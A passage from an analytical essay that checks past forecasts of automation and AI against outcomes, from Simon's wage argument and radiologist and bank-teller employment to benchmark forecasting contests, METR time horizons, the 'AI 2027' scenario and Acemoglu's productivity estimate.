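| Needs less capital | 0.02 | $0.40 | 10% | $28.00 |
| Needs much less labor but more capital | 0.0075 | $0.70 | 10% | $30.67 |
| The same, after capital becomes scarce | 0.0075 | $0.70 | 20% | $21.33 |

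As long as the interest rate stays the same, firms adopt a new method only if it is cheaper at the current wage, and competition then pushes the wage up. Wages can fall only if the new method uses so much capital that interest rates rise sharply.

This argument concerns wages and assumes that everyone has a job. On employment, Simon relied more on the record. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He was answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared long-run unemployment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had gone further, predicting unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". The American Interest's *lessons from the first automation crisis*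 (2020) quotes his argument that automatic machines are the equivalent of slave labor, and that anyone competing with them would have to accept a slave's conditions.

Simon was right about this. US unemployment was about 7% in 1985, higher than in 1966, but employment kept growing. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) counts 56 million more jobs in 1999 than in 1969, an increase of 70%. But Simon was too optimistic about incomes. In the letter he projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of about 3.5% a year, enough to double incomes in twenty years. After inflation, US output per person grew by only about half between 1966 and 1986.

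Simon's success on unemployment is weaker evidence than it looks. He predicted that people would keep their jobs even when machines could do all of their work. Machines never reached that point, so the decades after 1965 did not test the prediction under the conditions he expected. His formula also assumes that every method of production needs some labor, and without that assumption it would no longer tie wages to technology in the same way.

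### The left turn and the truck driver

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a causal reason why computers would struggle to drive. Their 2005 paper, adapted from the book, explains that a computer can replace a person at a task only if someone can put the relevant information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. The rules can be deductive, as in checking whether a credit card number matches a reservation, or inductive, meaning that a statistical model estimates them from past cases, as banks did to predict which mortgages would default.

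Levy and Murnane thought that turning a truck left across traffic failed both conditions. The driver combines what he sees and hears on the street with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel, and he could not state the rules he follows. They compared this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where no explanation prevents the first few falls.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for driving. But engineers did not need to, because computers could learn much of the task from examples, with better sensors to supply the information. Levy and Murnane knew about this kind of learning and mentioned neural networks, but they underestimated how far it would go. They did add "at least today" when they described which tasks could not be put into rules. Self-driving vehicles completed a long desert race in 2005, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless robotaxi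 service to the public near Phoenix.

Other people then made the opposite mistake. In September 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade, a period that ended in September 2026. Osborne and Frey argued in 2018, without setting a date, that all truck drivers would become exposed to automation once autonomous vehicles arrived, just as nearly all farm laborers in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor, whatever their soil or weather.

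Driverless cars are now an ordinary service in some cities. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each ride.

Trucks are further behind, although many people expected them to come first because most of the work is highway driving on known routes. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the sector in the early 2020s as a "graveyard" of failed startups, with what look like signs of life only now. The developer Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 and had an agreement to supply 500 trucks to one freight carrier. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports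 that some of the autonomous trucks on the state's roads have no backup driver. Aurora's competitor Kodiak was still preparing its driverless long-haul service in September and planned to start by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In August, two companies received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

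Meanwhile the number of truck drivers has grown. In the 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study that also provided the earlier warehouse example, Michael Handel tracked 27 occupations that writers on automation had named as vulnerable. Employment of heavy-truck drivers rose by 8.9% between 2008 and 2018. The bureau expected it to reach 2.06 million in 2029, but it was already about 2.2 million in 2024.

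Handel also explains why such forecasts start from too large a number. Some count about three million workers, but that figure includes delivery drivers, and far fewer people drive heavy trucks. Some heavy-truck drivers, such as those who drive cement trucks, do not work the long highway routes that suit automation best.

FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. If each truck runs day and night and does the work of three drivers, a year's production could replace roughly 3,000 of the 2.2 million drivers, or 0.14%. But if production doubled every year, the trucks built by the tenth year could do the work of all 2.2 million. So although the forecast for 2026 was wrong, we can't infer much from that about 2036.

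### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to much of modern AI, said at a 2016 Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was extrapolating from rapid progress in image recognition directly to advice about a profession. Others agreed. Handel quotes a paper in a leading radiology publication which suggested that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

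Hinton was partly right about capability. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. One of the best tests of such a system is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored the images for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

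But radiologists did not become scarcer. Handel uses American Medical Association figures because BLS did not track radiologists separately. The number who mainly treated patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians fell from about 4.4% in 2014 to 4.3% in 2019, a decline that began before Hinton spoke. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, counting only radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients, found about 37,500 in 2023. According to Mousa, US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. After inflation, the increase was about 10%.

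Mousa offers three explanations. Models that do well on test images often do worse in hospitals whose machines and patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software work without a doctor. And radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching.

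If AI halved the time radiologists spend on images, it would save 18% of their total working time. Demand for their services would then need to grow by about 22% (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22) to keep them all employed, which is plausible over a decade or two in an aging population. Demand also depends on what insurers pay for scans, as Handel points out, so nobody can say how much of radiology's growth happened despite AI and how much happened because AI still did so little of the work.

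In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This reasonably defends his forecast of what AI could do, but his advice was about how many radiologists to train. If US hospitals had followed it for five years, they would have trained roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists, more than an eighth of the current workforce.

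### Cash machines and bank tellers

The economist James Bessen made the cash machine the standard example of jobs surviving automation. He observed that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. By these figures, urban branches had 93% as many tellers in 2004 as in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the growth in branches made up for most of the jobs the machines had removed. Making up for all of them would have required 54% growth.

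MIT economist David Autor told a similar story in 2015. The number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread. Many people have since used the example to argue that AI will not reduce employment. But total US employment grew by about 40% over the same period, so tellers' share of the workforce was already shrinking. Cash machines may also explain less of the growth in branches than the story suggests, because a 1994 law made it much easier for banks to open branches in other states.

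The number of tellers then fell. BLS counted about 600,000 in 2008 and about 360,000 in 2022, a drop of 40%, and expected a further 15% fall by 2032. Cash machines had replaced only part of a teller's work, but customers had started to bank online and by phone, which can replace the visit to the branch, and banks were closing branches. The offsetting effect in Bessen's account depended on people wanting more branches, so it disappeared when they no longer wanted them.

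An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books had already stated this condition. It predicted that electronic equipment would probably not put many bank employees out of work, because banking was still growing, and added that an industry must grow as fast as its productivity to keep its workers. Unlike the later precedent, this forecast included a mechanism that people could monitor. Anyone who followed the number of bank branches after 2009 had a warning that teller jobs were at risk.

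### What the cases have in common

Simon's date for machines that could do everything was decades too early, while Levy and Murnane underestimated what computers could learn. The employment forecasts about truckers and radiologists failed because people inferred job losses directly from what a machine could do, without estimating adoption or demand. Simon and the 1965 essay did better on employment because they accounted for how the economy would respond. The history of bank tellers was a useful precedent only while the cause behind it lasted.

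Handel's list includes less famous cases. The table compares BLS projections with actual growth for some of the occupations that writers had named as vulnerable.

| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 22% | 49% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 14% | 30% |
| Laborers and material movers | −1% | 28% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 13% | 9% |
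| Reservation and ticket agents | 8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| All occupations | 10% | 7% |

The first four are among ten occupations that Handel considered exposed mainly to newer robots and AI. Total employment in those ten grew by 13.9%, about twice as fast as employment overall. It grew by only 2.7% in the other 17 occupations on the list, which had also faced earlier computing technology. Some writers correctly predicted job losses but gave the wrong reason. BLS researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to do-not-call lists and caller ID, and most of the fall in programming jobs to offshoring. The number of programmers has kept falling faster than BLS expected, to about 147,000 in 2022, already well below the 194,000 projected for 2029.

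Neither Handel's list nor the four cases are a random sample of predictions. People remember forecasts that were bold or made by someone famous, and often those that failed in an entertaining way. Few people remember who predicted that typists would disappear, but employment of word processors and typists fell by 80% between 1999 and 2018, according to Handel's figures. Counting famous mistakes therefore cannot show how often warnings about automation are wrong. The four cases can still refute general rules. The radiologists show that a profession doesn't always shrink once machines match it at its best-known task, and the tellers show that a job can survive one wave of automation but not the next.

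## How forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Assuming little change has been a poor way to forecast what AI systems can do, although it worked fairly well for forecasting the mix of occupations. Some of the people with the best records of forecasting political questions made the largest errors about AI capabilities.

Early forecasts of AI usually erred in the other direction, as Simon's did. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports their results. Expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", and forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they wrote. The data behind that pattern are limited,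 and most of the predictions were too vague to score. Better tests began in 2021, when researchers started collecting probabilities for measurable results on fixed dates.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether systems can recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to mislead them. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question.

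Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered both outcomes extremely unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

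The MATH record was set on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the forecasters would have *overestimated* progress. Because a single benchmark can jump like this, one year's result is a weak test of a forecaster.

But bad luck with the date explains at most part of the error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. In 2022 a system scored 50.3% on MATH, which was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. In 2021 he was himself surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

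In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, along with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well within the range he had expected. The MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time was too low, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

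Steinhardt ranked the crowd forecast on the platform Metaculus and his own about level in first place, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually good records, mostly on geopolitical questions. The ranking was provisional because the tournament's forecasts were for 2024, and Steinhardt had to judge them against Metaculus forecasts for that year.

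Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could also check the mechanism. He had combined overall trends with a list of specific improvements that might raise scores, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. Most of the improvements on his MATH list happened, and he judged that they were plausibly about as large as he had predicted. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His forecast is a rare case in which both the prediction and the causal reasoning were roughly right, but it covers only two benchmarks and one year.

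### The tournament of superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

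The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to results AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The Olympiad row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal performance in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
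| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups were badly wrong, though the experts did better than the superforecasters.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two naive models, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change model, but it was not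 more accurate than the trend model.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but few of its questions have resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares several of its forecasts with the results. He reports that he had expected faster progress than most. Three of his five forecasts had results within the range he had given, but the other two, both about benchmarks, greatly underestimated progress. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The best score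 was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and a system reached 53% a year early.

Panelists predicted AI use more accurately. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

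The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The LEAP survey asked experts whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 at 7%.

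One group of forecasters predicted AI benchmark results well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
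|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores understate what was known, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench while the survey was open. But these respondents still expected about 40% on FrontierMath a year earlier than Todd expected 32%. General enthusiasm about AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. The group forecast revenue much less accurately, predicting a combined annualized $16 billion for three leading AI companies when the actual figure was $30.4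 billion.

### How long a task AI can finish

Each of these benchmarks has a top score, so its trend has to end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form:

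odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 33% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a one-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

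*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon seemed to grow faster among more recent models, so by 2026 forecasters could extrapolate from either trend.

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast by about a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A 40-hour work week is 17.5 times as long, or 4.1 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a 40-hour horizon after 29 months, in January 2028. At four months per doubling, it would take 16 to 17 months, until December 2026. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues similarly expected week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-run trend and as early as late 2026 on the faster one.

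METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The faster trend was therefore about right, and the long-run trend was more than a year too slow. Most members of the LEAP panel also underestimated the pace. They expected the horizon for 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it did so in April.

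The estimates for the longest tasks are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The upper bound on one leading model's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modeling mistake, corrected in March, that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November results rely on a new set that includes much longer tasks.

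Fast growth makes such errors matter less in forecasts of dates. If the horizon doubles every four months, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about five months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it does not explain the growth since GPT-5, which was already past the easy range.

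### How "AI 2027" has been doing

"AI 2027" is the best-known causal forecast of AI capabilities. Kokotajlo, who had argued against the term "outside view", published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate programming and then AI research. The automated researchers build better AI systems, which speed up the research further, and superintelligence follows within about a year, during 2027.

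Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this to roughly 75% after seeing data up to July 2026. They also judged that most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that impressed people but were unreliable, were on schedule.

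The individual results varied. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's timeline model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed, and that graph contained an error. The horizon forecast can therefore be graded as accurate or clearly wrong, depending on which version the grader uses.

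*Checking in on AI-2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the scenario's SWE-Bench prediction remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September 2025. The post also listed a score of 80% for Opus 4.1, an August model, while the scenario's team used 74.5% for the same model. Developers often publish a second, higher score for a model that gets several attempts, which probably explains the gap. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the other forecasters did, and it defended that forecast six months after publication. Todd puts the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September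 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts first later, then earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, by late 2025 he had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he brought forward his median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed.

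In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. By the update's calculation, this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

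Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate concerns the feedback from AI to AI research, which is the most distinctive part of the scenario, the hardest to test, and the one that most needs testing.

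### Why good political forecasters fell behind

Generalist forecasters do well on political questions partly because they expect the status quo to continue, and most alarming events don't happen. The same habit helped them on some of the institute's technology questions. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about clean technology, but superforecasters less so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. On AI, the same caution made superforecasters less accurate than experts.

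The superforecasters may also have lacked information. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They had missed Minerva, the Google model that had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%. The AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it. Superforecasters are good largely because they update on news, which they can do only if they know where to look for it.

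Other forecasters misjudged how test scores relate to progress. On many tests, scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and adds two more each year will predict scores that are far too low.

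The rise in scores on earlier benchmarks after their release was a suitable reference class for AI forecasts. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post pointed out that scores on one language test, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as scores on MATH later did. One example is not enough to establish a base rate, and the reader offered it with hindsight. Still, a forecaster could have collected many such histories in 2021, and they would probably have justified a much wider range than the Hypermind forecasters gave.

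### Trend lines and causal models

Extrapolating trends has a better record of predicting AI capabilities than expecting little change, provided the forecaster picks the right trend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old and new rates, so they underestimated progress.

A causal argument could have helped with the choice, and Todd had one. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), would all keep working through 2028, though this didn't establish how fast progress would be. All four have kept working so far, but his forecasts for the end of 2026 were still too low on about half the measures.

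Causal models also rely on trends to predict how fast AI will progress. The model that the "AI 2027" team has used since December 2025 originally relied on METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will automate programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. The scenario's good results for 2025 are therefore largely evidence that its trends were accurate. The 2025 data hardly tested its further claim that the trends will steepen as AI takes over research.

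The forecast from an older causal model has changed even more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated from the computing power of the human brain that transformative AI would most likely arrive around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same approach with newer data on computing and algorithms gives dates around 2030. They note that modest changes in the model's biological assumptions can move the date by decades, and that no independent group has systematically tested the model. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, and Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates for it as a weak signal. They rate trends in computing power as a robust one.

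### Whether the scores measure what matters

A skeptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they show much about AI, because benchmarks become less informative as scores rise and test questions leak into training data. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many models have since clustered in the high 80s, where the test barely distinguishes them. Sarma and colleagues recount that when researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time. They add that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. But leaks cannot explain how AI solved open problems in mathematics, because those problems had no known answers.

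The choice of measure also affects how forecasts appear to have turned out. METR devised its time horizon in 2025 and then traced it back to 2019, and people might have paid less attention if the line had been less smooth. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in other indicators, such as computing power and publications. This weakens the claim that AI always beats expectations. The choice of measure is less of a problem for the results above, because the tournament and the surveys fixed their questions in advance, and METR's line has risen faster since its publication than it did before.

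The most serious doubt is whether the scores carry over to real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human completion times are for people new to a project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the experiment is a reason not to judge usefulness by impressions. Customers have paid far more for AI than even optimistic forecasters expected, which is evidence that it is useful at work.

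METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Erdil distrusts extrapolation for tasks of this kind, since a forecaster has no trend to extend when none of the designs are useful.

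## Claims of rapid growth, cures and catastrophe, which have few precedents

METR's tests leave out much of the open-ended work that the boldest claims about AI depend on. Some forecasters expect AI to multiply economic growth or cure most diseases within a decade or so. Others fear that people could permanently lose control of it. None of these things has ever happened, so there is no past frequency to base a forecast on. But a forecaster can still assess both the promises and the warnings by comparing each claim with the closest past cases, breaking it into causal steps, and checking which steps have evidence.

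### Acemoglu's estimate of growth

Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that new jobs will always match lost ones, has also published one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he treats the economy as a collection of tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem. For small changes, this theorem puts the gain in a whole economy's productivity at the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there. Erdil reconstructs the calculation in four steps:

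1. Language models could automate about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of those, and 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks firms would save about 30% of labor costs. Labor makes up about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%.
4. When a task costs 15% less, the same money buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much of it, a gain of 17.6%. For the whole economy, 4.6% × 17.6% is about 0.8% over ten years.

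Acemoglu's own figure is at most 0.66%. Multiplying 4.6% by the 15% saving itself gives 0.7%, which closes most of the gap. Both numbers refer to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts GDP growth somewhat higher, at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, because higher productivity also attracts investment. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the early studies measured AI's help with tasks that are easy to learn, and some of the later gains would have to come from harder ones.

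Each input to the calculation comes from research, but the inputs don't all describe the same technology. The 20% comes from a study of language models and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu had to assume that the 23% also applies to language models and would still hold as AI got cheaper. The table shows Erdil's version of the calculation with different inputs.

| Assumption | Tasks automated | Cost saving on them | Gain in output |
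|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's reconstruction | 4.6% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Savings twice as large | 4.6% | 30% | 2.0% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 20% | 15% | 3.5% |
| A quarter of all tasks, with larger savings | 25% | 37.5% | 15% |

The last row gives one way to reach Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 15% gain in productivity. In 2024 the bank's economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to eventually automate about a quarter of all work tasks. So Briggs and Acemoglu disagree largely about how many tasks firms will find worth automating, and how soon. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its activities. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's.

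*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a different objection, that the paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but its formula omits the most important channels. A new technology can make new products possible as well as make existing tasks cheaper. Electricity made refrigerators and radio possible, and a study of which tasks electric motors could take over in 1890 would have missed them. Acemoglu could answer that nobody has a number for products that do not exist yet. That is true, but it means that 0.66% is an estimate of one effect of AI, and people often quote it as an estimate of the total.

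### From 2% to 20% a year

US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. The table adds the forecasts to that rate and compares the totals with the most extreme claim, which its supporters call explosive growth.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Past average | 2.0% | 22% |
| Past average plus Acemoglu's 0.66% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Past average plus Goldman's 15% | 3.4% | 40% |
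| Explosive growth | 20% | 519% |

The case for explosive growth rests almost entirely on a causal argument. If AI can do research, including research on better AI, each discovery helps fund more AI researchers, who make further discoveries. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, calculates that ten years of 20% annual growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, enough to go "from covered wagons to rocket ships". Clancy doubts that economists' models can be trusted so far outside experience, because economists choose their simplifications to suit the economies they know.

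Supporters of rapid-growth claims can appeal to a longer record. For most of history the world economy grew by well under 0.1% a year, so someone in 1700 who judged by the past would have rejected 2% growth as absurd. Robin Hanson's projection of an economy that doubles every week or two relies on such accelerations. They show that growth can jump, but there have been very few of them, each with different causes, so we can't use them to estimate the probability that AI will cause the next jump by a certain date.

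### Adoption as the slow link

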